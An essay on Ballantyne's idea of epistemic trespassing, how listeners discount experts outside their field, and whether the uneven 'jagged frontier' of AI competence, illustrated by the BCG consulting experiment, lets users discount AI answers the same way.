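# Epistemic trespassing and the uneven competence of AI systems

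## What epistemic trespassing is and how listeners discount it

Epistemic trespassing means passing judgment on questions outside one's field of competence. The usual example is Linus Pauling, an American chemist who won Nobel Prizes for his chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later declared that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers' studies found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets funded his vitamin C campaign and made fortunes from the supplements.

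The term comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, whose paper *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) asks what people like Pauling do wrong and whether they ever have an excuse. Their listeners have the more practical problem of deciding how much to trust them. Anyone who knows that Pauling was a chemist can take his word on chemical bonds and give it less weight on cancer. This is discounting, and it takes little effort because the listener doesn't need to know anything about vitamin C. A similar habit would be useful with AI systems, which do some tasks well and fail at others that look no harder, but whether it carries over to them depends on how discounting works with people.

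### Ballantyne's account

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. A field may be as wide as biochemistry or extremely narrow, so it need not match any university department. Fields can also overlap, as when biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same questions with different tools. On his definition, an expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still differ in depth, disagree with one another, and be wrong. Isaac Newton counts as an expert in the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken, because he had the evidence and skills it required. Ballantyne adds that when people call someone an expert in a whole discipline, they are normally describing a social standing. The public sees this standing, which may extend far beyond the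 person's competence.

Since expertise consists of evidence and skill, there are three ways to trespass. An expert may have the skills another field requires but not its evidence, like a statistician who comments on a drug without having read its trials. An expert may also have read the other field's evidence without being able to interpret it, or may lack both the evidence and the skills.

Pauling's trespassing was obvious, but Ballantyne thinks a good deal of trespassing is harder to spot because it happens on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. The cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Philosophers used to handle the question of whether people have free will with analysis and thought experiments, but neuroscientists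 and psychologists have since produced findings that bear on it. A philosopher who still uses only the old methods has therefore become a trespasser without changing subject.

Ballantyne sees two respectable responses to trespassing. One is to acquire the missing competence, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned enough of the relevant science to judge its bearing on free will. The other is to retreat to narrower questions that one's own field can settle, or to conditional claims such as "if the neuroscientists are right about this, then that follows". Retreat is harder than it looks, because the narrower questions often require knowledge of several fields too.

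Ballantyne proposes a principle for people who do neither. If an expert accepts a claim but recognises that she lacks another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence, she has a reason to lower her confidence in the claim. The exception is when she also has reason to accept a defence, meaning a fact which shows that she broke no rule of good judgment. Philosophers call her reason for doubt higher-order evidence, because it concerns how she formed her belief and bears only indirectly on the claim. If Pauling had admitted to himself that he was trespassing, he would have learned that he had formed his belief about vitamin C in an unreliable way, but nothing new about vitamin C itself.

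Ballantyne thinks a trespasser has reason to doubt that her own field's resources are enough, because she knows that her question draws on several fields. One might object that a reliable method stays reliable when other methods exist. For example, a mechanic who has run a good five-minute test on an engine can sensibly ignore a second test that takes several hours. Ballantyne agrees about the mechanic, but thinks the mechanic has no such reason for doubt.

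Whether the trespass is justified then depends on the trespasser's defence, and Ballantyne considers three. She can claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes right, since nobody needs to master astrology before dismissing it. But to know this about a serious field, she must either rely on people inside it or learn it herself, in which case she is no longer trespassing. She can claim instead that her own evidence settles the matter, but she then has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

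Ballantyne expects the most popular defence of trespassing to be that skills transfer. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that a scientist would lack. Even if he were right about skills, he would still need the evidence from philosophy of religion. Psychologists have studied transfer since the early twentieth century, with discouraging results when the new setting differs much from the old one.

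Transfer does happen when the new task is nearly the same as the old one and little time has passed. In an experiment from 1908 and a replication from 1941, boys shot at a target under water, and one group first heard an explanation of how light bends at the surface. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who knew about refraction needed fewer shots to adjust. In other studies that Ballantyne reviews, transfer failed. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn on the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school, and people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People also apply skills to problems that those skills can't solve. When researchers asked middle-school pupils the age of a ship's captain, given only that the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters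 gave a number.

Ballantyne concludes from this that skills can transfer between fields, but a trespasser seldom has good reason to believe that hers have, because she has no track record in the new field and lacks the background knowledge that general habits of careful thinking depend on. Similarly, a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied it should demonstrate the ability by playing some.

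The principle helps only people who notice that they are trespassing, and Ballantyne expects many not to. He cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who are ignorant in some domain tend not to know it, because they lack the knowledge they would need to see that they judge badly. He recommends that trespassers work with colleagues from the other field who can test their answers, an arrangement he compares to a right of way across someone's land. Without such an arrangement, any protection has to come from the listener.

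### Replies to Ballantyne

Some philosophers think it is wrong to picture fields as fenced land, because fields overlap and some sit wholly inside others. Lung specialists have to learn a good deal of pharmacology, so one who hears a pharmacist misstate the effect of a common inhaler can correct the mistake with some authority. Experts in overlapping fields correct one another every day, and good work often depends on it. On this view, people should listen with interest to experts from nearby fields and be suspicious only of those from distant ones.

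The two sides disagree less than their metaphors make it seem. If a field is a set of questions and expertise means clearing a threshold, the lung specialist is already an expert on that inhaler, even without a diploma in the subject. The two sides differ in their starting presumption, and for neighbouring fields the more charitable one seems right. This is unwelcome for listeners, though, because if competence extends beyond a person's title by an amount that depends on how two fields overlap, the title is at best a rough guide to where the competence ends.

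In *Mind the guardrails*, the philosophers Levy and Varley accept that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most of their colleagues have recognised, but argue that this is not enough to justify trespassing. A justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the opinions and the shape of the debates in the other field seriously and being cautious in dissent. Levy and Varley think this is largely a kind of know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and that outsiders almost always lack it. Their account fits Pauling well. A chemist of his ability could presumably follow a clinical trial, but he treated the medical researchers' verdict as misconduct when he might have treated it as evidence.

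Ballantyne locates the fault in the trespasser's own beliefs. DiPaolo (2022) thinks that an account of the fault should apply even to trespassers who do not acknowledge what they are doing, and that it should have something to do with their being experts. A lawyer who lectures his family about vaccines at dinner may reason as badly as any trespasser, but few people would worry about him, because nobody at the table believes him on account of his law degree. DiPaolo argues that novices are vulnerable because they depend on experts, so experts have an obligation to speak only from their expertise wherever novices could easily mistake an inexpert opinion for an authoritative one. Trespassers who break this obligation abuse their authority. If that is right, a trespass is more serious the harder it is for the audience to tell where the speaker's expertise ends.

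The trespasser also need not have told any lie that the audience could catch. *Pseudoexpertise*, a conceptual analysis of fake experts, distinguishes them from trespassers on this basis. When the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson remarks on philosophy, he does not claim to be a philosopher, but his authority still carries over.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects to drawing the boundaries at all, asking in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to decide who is trespassing. Dawkins has worked mainly on religion for at least a decade and no longer does biology, and Smith sees no reason why the subject should belong to philosophers of religion when clergy and sociologists also have claims to it. Members of expert communities mostly certify one another. Smith thinks this let string theorists and one school of macroeconomists keep their standing as experts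 for years without the expertise they claimed, which he calls epistemic squatting. He also describes benefits of trespassing that Ballantyne leaves out. John von Neumann, a mathematician, contributed to economics. In one study, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group found more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own.

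Ballantyne can answer some of this, because he objects only to holding a confident opinion about a question in another field, not to investigating it. A roofer with a new idea about kneepads is not trespassing if someone else tests it. Smith's example from the pandemic is harder for him to answer. Early in 2020 the writer Zeynep Tufekci publicly opposed the official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later conceded that she had been right. Smith grants that many other outsiders played down the virus and spread falsehoods about vaccines. An audience that judged by field alone would have treated Tufekci and these outsiders alike.

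Specialists also disagree about whose field a question belongs to. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of Canadian guidance on breast screening, accuses the national task force of trespassing. Nephrologists chaired its breast-screening panel in 2011 and 2018, and the teams included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. Panel members could reply that weighing the benefits and harms of screening a whole population is a job for people who evaluate evidence, and that the radiologists are the ones trespassing. The two sides can agree on who sat on the panel and still disagree about which set of questions it was answering, and Ballantyne's definition of a field does not settle that.

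### When discounting protects the listener

Discounting can be put in numbers. Suppose that before anyone speaks, a listener gives a claim the probability p, and that the speaker gets questions of this kind right with frequency r, whether the true answer is yes or no. On hearing the speaker assert the claim, the listener should move to

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

A sceptical listener might have given the claim that vitamin C treats cancer a prior probability p of 5% (the figures here are only for illustration). If the speaker is right 95% of the time, the listener should raise that estimate to 50%. If the speaker is right 55% of the time, the listener should raise it to only about 6%. At r = 50%, the speaker's word provides no evidence and the estimate stays at 5%. Discounting therefore leaves the estimate roughly where it was, rather than lowering it. It helps only if the listener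 uses the right r, and a listener who applies Pauling's r for chemistry to his claims about cancer will be badly misled.

This discounting works only if listeners can see the boundary of the speaker's expertise before hearing the answer, the speaker's competence is fairly even on each side of it, and the boundary stays in place long enough for people to learn it.

Before she hears the answer, a listener needs some sign that the speaker has strayed, such as a mismatch between the speaker's job title and the topic. If she concludes that the speaker has strayed because the answer sounds absurd, her reasoning is circular, since she is relying on her own opinion of the answer and didn't need the boundary. She could also decide that every expert she dislikes has strayed.

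Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that judges, litigators and jurors can often recognise trespassing witnesses from their credentials and track record, and that judges should not let recognisable trespassers testify as experts. He also argues that a witness doesn't do enough to avoid trespassing by merely adding that she is not speaking as an expert.

The philosopher Neil Levy is much more pessimistic about listeners outside the courtroom. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) examines the tests that philosophers have recommended to laypeople for choosing between experts, such as credentials, track record, agreement among peers and conflicts of interest. Levy argues that applying any of them reliably in a live dispute takes expertise that laypeople lack. So does spotting a trespasser, since one must judge where a field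 ends and whether skills from the next field carry over. During the pandemic, an expert on the evolution of viruses could comment on whether lockdowns did more good than harm, and to most of the public that looked like a question about viruses. Levy sees it as largely a question about economic and social costs, which such an expert typically cannot assess. Scientists report the same difficulty in *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists. One concern was that audiences cannot judge what lies outside a scientist's expertise and so trust scientists to stay within it. The interviewees themselves found neighbouring areas hard to separate.

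Satta and Levy are probably both right, but about different boundaries. Listeners can tell chemistry from cancer treatment, and they notice the difference sooner if a lawyer points it out, but specialists argue over where virology ends and pandemic policy begins.

Experiments can test whether ordinary people discount claims made outside an expert's field when the boundary is clear. In one, which its researchers describe on the site Social Science Space, participants read newspaper-style opinion pieces by social science scholars or by practitioners. They rated the author's trustworthiness, expertise and legitimacy, and said whether they wanted to read the rest of the article, which was behind a paywall. Participants trusted the scholars more than the practitioners, but mainly when an economist wrote about the economy, a sociologist about social outcomes or a management scholar about firms.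 Outside the scholar's own field, the advantage largely disappeared. The researchers saw the same pattern across countries, with partial replications in Britain and Spain.

Readers adjusted their trust in the direction the formula recommends, but the discount was mild. Scholars lost their extra credit and ended up about level with practitioners. The mismatch was also as easy as possible to notice, because the author's discipline and the topic appeared side by side on the page. The ratings measure only trust, so they cannot show whether readers discounted by the right amount. That would require knowing how often economists, for example, are wrong about families.

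Labels alone have some effect too. PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* describes an online experiment in which the researcher Reyes Cordova showed 1,054 American adults four claims, about immigration and crime, taxation and government revenue, genetically modified foods, and climate change. Depending on the group, the claims came from an expert in a specific field, a "scientist" or no named source. According to the headline, the labels made a difference, though liberals trusted experts more than conservatives did. The experiment did not include experts speaking outside their field, so it supports only the claim that listeners notice what kind of expert is talking.

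People also discount what speakers say when they should not. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, describe research in which some members of the public dismissed scientists as untrustworthy and not competent enough to judge the topics. These people overwhelmingly lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method, and they believed that scientists can say whatever they like and use data only for show. Participants who understood the method well were more deferential. Because the discounting was linked to gaps in the listeners' own knowledge, there is no reason to expect it to match the areas where a speaker is weak.

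Listeners can easily overlook how even a speaker's competence is, because it seems natural to give her one accuracy rate inside her field and another outside it. Suppose she is right 55% of the time outside her field, but this averages 90% on half the questions and 20% on the other half. A listener who cannot tell the halves apart does best to use 55%, which is correct on average but too low for the first half and too high for the second. A weak spot inside her field does more damage, because the listener is not on guard there.

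Human experts satisfy this condition only roughly. In a study by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne discusses, historians and high-school seniors interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Their performance formed something like a slope, with specialists in American history doing best, historians of other subjects next and the students last. A listener could have guessed that order from the job titles, which is why titles are useful. But the children who could add on the street and not at school were competent in only part of a single skill, and no title marks where that competence ended. Titles can also miss competence outside a field, as in Tufekci's case, where the average outsider was unreliable but she was right.

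The boundary of a person's competence moves slowly, because extending it takes study. Mele had to learn the science before he could judge its bearing on free will. Nate Silver made his name analysing baseball statistics and was an outsider when he began forecasting elections, but most people now know him for the forecasts. Philosophers and Dawkins's readers disagree about whether he has become competent on religion, but a listener who still thinks of him only as a biologist is using an old label. Reputations lag behind such changes, but a career is usually long enough for them to catch up.

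## The jagged frontier and the consulting experiment

A person's job title lets others guess roughly where their competence ends. General-purpose AI systems have no job titles, and they often do badly at tasks that seem similar to ones they do well. In 2023, OpenAI's model GPT-4 could write a good sonnet, but when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words, it consistently wrote too many or too few. Most people would have expected the two tasks to be about equally hard. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, used this example in his newsletter One Useful Thing to explain what he and his co-authors had named the jagged frontier.

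The jagged frontier is the uneven line between the tasks an AI does well and the tasks it does badly, when the two look equally hard to people. Mollick compares it to a fortress wall. The AI can do everything inside the wall, and tasks get harder with distance from the centre. If AI and people found the same things hard, the wall would be a circle. Instead, it juts out in some places and folds back towards the centre in others, and nobody can see it.

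On this definition, jaggedness is a mismatch between a system's abilities and people's expectations. GPT-4 processes text as tokens, chunks that don't always match whole words, and Mollick thinks this explains its trouble with the 50-word poem. A frontier that looks jagged to people could therefore still follow a rule, though perhaps not one they would think of.

### Specialists, random errors and low scores

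Pauling understood chemical bonds and misjudged cancer treatment, but nobody would call him jagged for that. He was a specialist, and a specialist's competence usually declines gradually with distance from the specialty, as it did among the historians in Wineburg's study. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in current AI. This is a difference of degree, since the Brazilian children who could do sums on the street but not at school were jagged too.

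In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Mollick distinguishes AI from a calculator, which is superhuman at one thing and useless at everything else. He argues that AI already does a wide range of intellectual work, including work nobody specifically trained it for. That breadth makes its weak spots a problem for users, because someone who has just had a good answer from a chatbot about one clause of a contract will naturally ask about the next, which it may get wrong.

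Random error is a different problem. If a system gets one question in ten wrong at random, a user can be 90% confident in each answer. She can also remove most of the errors by asking repeatedly, because if each attempt errs independently, the majority answer out of five is right about 99% of the time. In a weak spot, the same wrong answer tends to come back. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) accordingly defines jagged competence as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Users will often find it hard to tell random errors from weak spots, though. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans points out that small changes in phrasing, formatting or length can flip a model's performance. A user who cannot see what made the difference will put it down to chance.

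Gans also explains that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use productively, because the imperfections of generative AI are often "local" and "opaque". Suppose one in fifty of a firm's contract questions concerns a particular kind of clause, and a system answers 40% of those questions correctly and 99% of the rest. Its average is still about 98%. A lawyer who relies on that average and adopts the system's answers will be wrong about that clause more often than not. A uniformly mediocre system would be easier for her to use, because she would know to check everything.

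### How the word acquired two meanings

Mollick and his colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 working paper about an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with for the strange fact that the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with some very dumb ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

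According to Garson O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the working paper, and Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and had perhaps come across it. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term. Gans credits Karpathy, while Helen Toner, in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the idea to Mollick's study and says that Karpathy popularised it.

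The word "jagged" has since come to describe several kinds of unevenness, which *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) sorts in a table. Two meanings matter most here, and writers often switch between them. The first is about what a model can do by itself. Karpathy meant this, and so did Toner when she described models that got about half the questions right on a test of PhD-level knowledge but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also means this when it calls the cognitive profile of current systems "jagged".

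The other meaning concerns whether people do better or worse work with the AI's help. The consulting study moved towards this meaning between versions. The abstract of the 2023 working paper contrasted tasks that AI does easily with tasks outside its capability. The final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Its abstract contrasts tasks on which AI assistance improves performance with tasks on which it makes performance worse.

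A model's weak spot does no harm if people catch its mistakes, and people can make poor use of a model that could have helped them. Whether a model helps also depends heavily on how good people already are at the task. If a model is right on 65% of some kind of question and people simply adopt its answers, someone who would have been right 85% of the time does worse with it, and someone who would have been right 40% of the time does better.

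Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite mixed evidence for this pattern. In a study of law school exams, AI greatly helped the weakest students, while the stronger students did worse with it. Among small-business owners in Kenya, however, high performers benefited from AI-generated advice and low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

A model's own ability determines r, which in discounting is how often the model is right about questions of this kind. How well people do with the model also depends on the r they assume and how carefully they check its answers. The consulting experiment compared people's work, so it gives indirect evidence of GPT-4's own ability.

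### The experiment

The participants were 758 junior BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff at that level. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting in videos and documents. Everyone with access used the same version of GPT-4, from the end of April 2023, through a platform built for the company. Consultants who made an honest effort earned credit that affected their annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost this credit, and supervisors learned who placed in the top 20%.

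The researchers also divided the consultants into two groups. One group of 385 developed a new product, and the other group of 373 solved a business case. BCG professionals designed both sets of tasks to be realistic and comparably complex. The researchers tested the tasks several times beforehand to make sure that the product work was within GPT-4's abilities and the business case was not.

The product group was given 18 tasks, from inventing a shoe for a neglected market or sport to launching it. They proposed at least ten ideas, divided the footwear market into segments, wrote a press release, and drafted a memo to inspire the staff. An executive at a leading footwear company confirmed that the company develops shoes in much the same way. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the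 overview averaged 5.9, so AI raised quality by roughly 32%. Mollick reported 40% in his newsletter in 2023, when the first working paper came out. Consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

Quality rose in all four graded categories: creativity, analytical thinking, writing and persuasiveness. The researchers later had design students with footwear experience regrade all 18 tasks, and these graders found somewhat larger gains, of 36% to 39%.

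*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of that gap would probably have appeared without AI, because a low score on a single task is partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat.

### A case built to mislead

For the business case, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would not, at least without extensive human guidance. Mollick says this was hard to find because the model was surprisingly capable. The researchers adapted a case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews, which came with a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders.

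The case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words that recommended a brand, explained why and suggested ways to improve that brand.

The researchers made the spreadsheet look complete, so that someone could choose a brand from the figures alone. But the interview notes contained subtle details that changed the meaning of the figures. A careful reader could find these details, and a consultant who took them into account would choose a different brand. In the pretests, GPT-4 tended to miss them when it received the instructions, data and interviews together. According to the institute's summary, the model processed the numbers correctly but overlooked the crucial point in the interviews.

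Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and were given the overview. The table also gives two other measures of the same work.

| Consultants working on the brand case | Right brand | Coherence of the note (1–10) | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
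| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The two groups with AI were on average 19 percentage points less accurate than the group without. The abstract calls this "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%. The overview, which had raised quality on the product tasks, seems to have lowered accuracy here, though the gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

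Accounts of the fall differ slightly. Karim Lakhani, one of the co-authors, told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that the fault lay with users rather than the technology, since the model came with no user guide and people treated it like a search engine. BCG reports that the researchers knew GPT-4 would probably mislead anyone who relied on it completely. Both can be true, because GPT-4 tended to get the case wrong and the consultants had to notice. If its usual answer was wrong, as the researchers intended, most of the 65% of AI users who still chose the right brand must have done more than accept it.

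Interviews with the participants, which the researchers describe in Fortune (2023), suggest why others did not. GPT-4 could justify almost any recommendation, even an incorrect one, and participants tended to rely on its recommendations when they should have questioned its logic.

### Why a listener could not have seen it coming

Pauling's listeners could tell he was outside his field, because cancer is not chemistry. The consultants' clients had no similar way to tell where GPT-4 was unreliable, because launching a shoe and choosing a brand are both ordinary work for a management consultant. BCG uses some forms of these tasks to screen job applicants. A client who trusted GPT-4 on consulting matters would have been right to do so for the product launch but wrong for the Kleding brand choice.

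A finer label does not obviously help. "Analysis" is too broad, because dividing a market into segments is also analysis, and analytical thinking was among the categories in which AI improved the work. "Cases in which interviews change the meaning of the figures" is narrower, but a listener can recognise such a case only by reading the interviews closely. By then she has done most of the work of solving it, so the label is useless for deciding when to discount the AI's answer.

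BCG does offer a rule that people could apply beforehand, which is that current models are better at producing new ideas than at weighing nuanced qualitative and quantitative evidence to answer a complex question. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a research review that similarly found larger gains from AI in creating content than in making decisions. If the rule is reliable, people may be able to recognise the boundary of AI's competence, but it would fall between types of task within every profession. A single business case is too little evidence to show that the rule is reliable.

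Listeners who cannot see the boundary may judge an answer by its quality instead, and here the results are more discouraging. BCG consultants outside the study and business students, who did not know which brand was right, rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was. They gave higher ratings to notes written with AI, even those that recommended the wrong brand. Among notes that recommended the wrong brand, those written without AI averaged 5.3. Those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.8 points higher, or 1.4 points higher if the consultant had also seen the overview. A wrong note written with AI therefore scored around 7, while a right note written without it averaged just under 6. Someone choosing between the two by how well they were argued would usually have picked the wrong one.

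The estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. Comparing only the consultants who were wrong also biases the result in AI's favour, since the group with AI includes people who would have solved the case without it and may be better writers. Some of the polish may therefore come from the consultants rather than GPT-4, but either way the reader sees a well-argued recommendation that is wrong.

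These ratings also raise a question about the 18 product tasks. Graders judged the quality of those answers, because a request for shoe ideas has no single right answer. On the brand case, the researchers also measured correctness, and AI users still came out ahead when graders rated the coherence of their notes. Some of the contrast between the product tasks and the brand case may therefore come from how they were measured, and graders could have missed a flaw in a shoe launch that only the market would expose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that several groups of graders with different backgrounds agreed, which they take as strong evidence that AI-generated writing did not systematically fool them. This agreement is more reassuring about the creativity of the ideas than about errors that none of the graders could have detected.

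### Limits and later evidence

The researchers chose the only task outside the frontier because GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment therefore shows that a weak spot can lie within a profession's ordinary work, but not how common such weak spots are. A listener would behave very differently if they affected one task in three than if they affected one in a thousand. Mollick's remark that a suitable case was hard to find suggests that they were not everywhere even in 2023. But the researchers needed a task on which good consultants would consistently beat the AI, which is a much stricter requirement than a task on which the AI makes mistakes.

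The claim that the tasks looked equally hard rests mainly on the judgment of the people who designed them. The 11 BCG managing directors and partners who reviewed the tasks confirmed that the skills involved mattered for recruitment and promotion, not that the tasks looked equally hard. Since nobody did both sets, the results also cannot show whether a consultant who saw both would have trusted GPT-4 less on the case. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but not the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The participants were early in their careers and worked in a setting that strongly encouraged AI use.

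OpenAI and its competitors have long since replaced the GPT-4 of April 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that the best systems have since passed expert baselines on many well-specified tasks, although the frontier remains jagged. There is no known rerun of the Kleding case on a later model, and no known direct replication of the experiment. A current model might well notice what the interviews imply, but testing this would take care, because descriptions of the case and its trap have been online since 2023 and could be in the model's training data.

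The closest follow-up is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with over 500 participants. Each did one of three tasks from their own profession, either without AI or with one of thirteen models. The tasks took about 26 minutes each and included statistical tests, presentation slides and the evaluation of vendor contracts. Most participants came from an online research platform, and the researchers recruited a smaller number of experienced professionals directly. This design is better suited than BCG's to measuring how the benefit of AI varies between models, but it doesn't show whether a newer model would still choose the wrong brand for Kleding.

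## Whether an AI can trespass at all

Anyone who remembered that Pauling was a chemist could discount his views on cancer. Users of AI systems could protect themselves in much the same way if the following argument is sound:

1. An AI that answers confidently beyond its competence is trespassing.
2. Its weak spots follow lines that listeners can recognise.
3. Listeners can learn those lines, unaided or from published measurements.
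4. The lines last long enough to be worth learning.

So the idea of trespassing still does useful work for AI.

Experiments can test the last three premises. The first is partly a question about how to use the word "trespass", and a listener could manage without it. A cook who has learned that her thermometer misreads above 200 degrees ignores it there without accusing it of anything. But calling an AI a trespasser also implies that trust earned on one subject is misleading people on another, and that somebody is at fault. If an AI can't trespass, neither implication follows automatically, and users are left with the ordinary advice to find out how reliable a tool is.

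On Ballantyne's definition, a trespasser is competent in one field, lacks competence in another, and passes judgment in the second anyway. Five cases show how well these conditions fit AI systems.

### Five cases

The AI case closest to Pauling's would be a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in law but answers questions in both with the same confidence. Real models do differ by subject. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the results page of a company that tests AI models, showed models from three different labs leading the six subject areas of one knowledge test between them, including law and health. But rankings don't show whether a model has expertise. A model could come first in science and fifth in law while clearing the threshold for expertise in both, or in neither. A model that clears it in only one seems to meet all three conditions.

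Even so, a general-purpose model, unlike Pauling, has no home field that people know it by. Ballantyne recalls the craftsmen in Plato's *Apology*, whose success in their crafts convinced them that they were also wise about the most important matters. With a chatbot, the user is the one likely to make this mistake. If it solved her chemistry homework, she may assume that its reading of her lease is sound. A user who has only asked about leases can't reason this way, so her trust must come from something else, such as the product's reputation or its fluent prose.

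A model may also fail a reworded version of a question it has just answered. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but may fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". This is one question in two wordings, so the model has not left its field. Ballantyne's fields can be very narrow, but if sums phrased as instructions counted as a separate field, almost any mistake would fall in some tiny field where the speaker is incompetent, and trespassing would just mean being wrong. Nobody would call the Brazilian children trespassers for getting their sums wrong at school. More accurately, the model was worse at addition than its first success suggested. Some of these failures are also due to chance, because many products are set up to vary their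 answers even when the prompt stays the same.

A model that answers but expresses uncertainty is harder to classify. A sincere hedge looks like the right response under Ballantyne's principle, but Satta thinks a disclaimer is not enough for an expert witness, because a jury that has already accepted the witness as an authority may ignore it.

A hedge is useful to the listener if it separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of legal questions right and hedges on half of them. If it is right on 90% of the questions it answers without a hedge and on 30% of the others, the hedge is very informative. If it is right on 60% of both, the hedge is useless. A stock warning that AI can make mistakes is useless in the same way because it appears under every answer, whether the subject is chemistry or law.

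Models often leave out hedges where they are most needed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), which extends earlier work on English to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, finds that models often express strong certainty when they are wrong. Better internal estimates of confidence would not necessarily solve this. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that a model's confidence scores can match its accuracy perfectly while its wording misleads each user about how certain an answer is. A model that hedges in the right places, in words the user sees, is not trespassing in any sense that should worry the user.

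Being asked a question excuses a model for answering outside its competence only if the question leaves no room to decline, as in a multiple-choice test where the model must pick a letter. Ballantyne describes journalists coaxing sound bites out of celebrity academics on camera. He explains the academics' trespassing by the temptation but does not excuse it, since they could have declined. Whether a model could have declined depends on its training. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "unbounded competence" for the tendency of general-purpose models to respond on any topic, whatever their expertise. Developers first train a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a refusal is rarely the most likely continuation. Later training teaches it to refuse unsafe requests, but does not systematically teach it to refuse when it lacks the knowledge. This training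 explains why models answer anyway, but it does not make answering unavoidable.

The last case is a system that passes a legal question to a specialised model. A general practitioner who refers a patient to a cardiologist is doing what a modest expert should, and Ballantyne accepts that novices can responsibly take answers from expert testimony. If the legal model is competent and the first model only relays its answer, there has been no trespass. But the first model has to recognise that the question is a legal one it can't handle, so its weak spots affect which questions it refers. For example, it may treat a tax question as arithmetic and never pass it on. The user may also be unable to tell which model produced the answer, and then she can't judge it by the specialist's record.

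A specialised model can limit the damage from a bad referral if it refuses questions outside its domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* argues that this reduces expected harm, because the model no longer makes errors on subjects where it is unreliable. The argument leaves out the correct answers that are also lost. If a model would be right about tenancy law 60% of the time, a user with no lawyer might be better off with its answers than with a refusal.

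### Wrong answers where older models gave none

Researchers have measured whether models decline when they should. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series, and the BLOOM series built by the open research project BigScience. They gave the models addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rescheduling an agenda, with 15 prompt wordings for each kind of task. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

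Their key measure is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of avoiding, among those it did not get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and avoids 10, the share is 75%. The researchers call this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge and nearly a synonym for trespassing.

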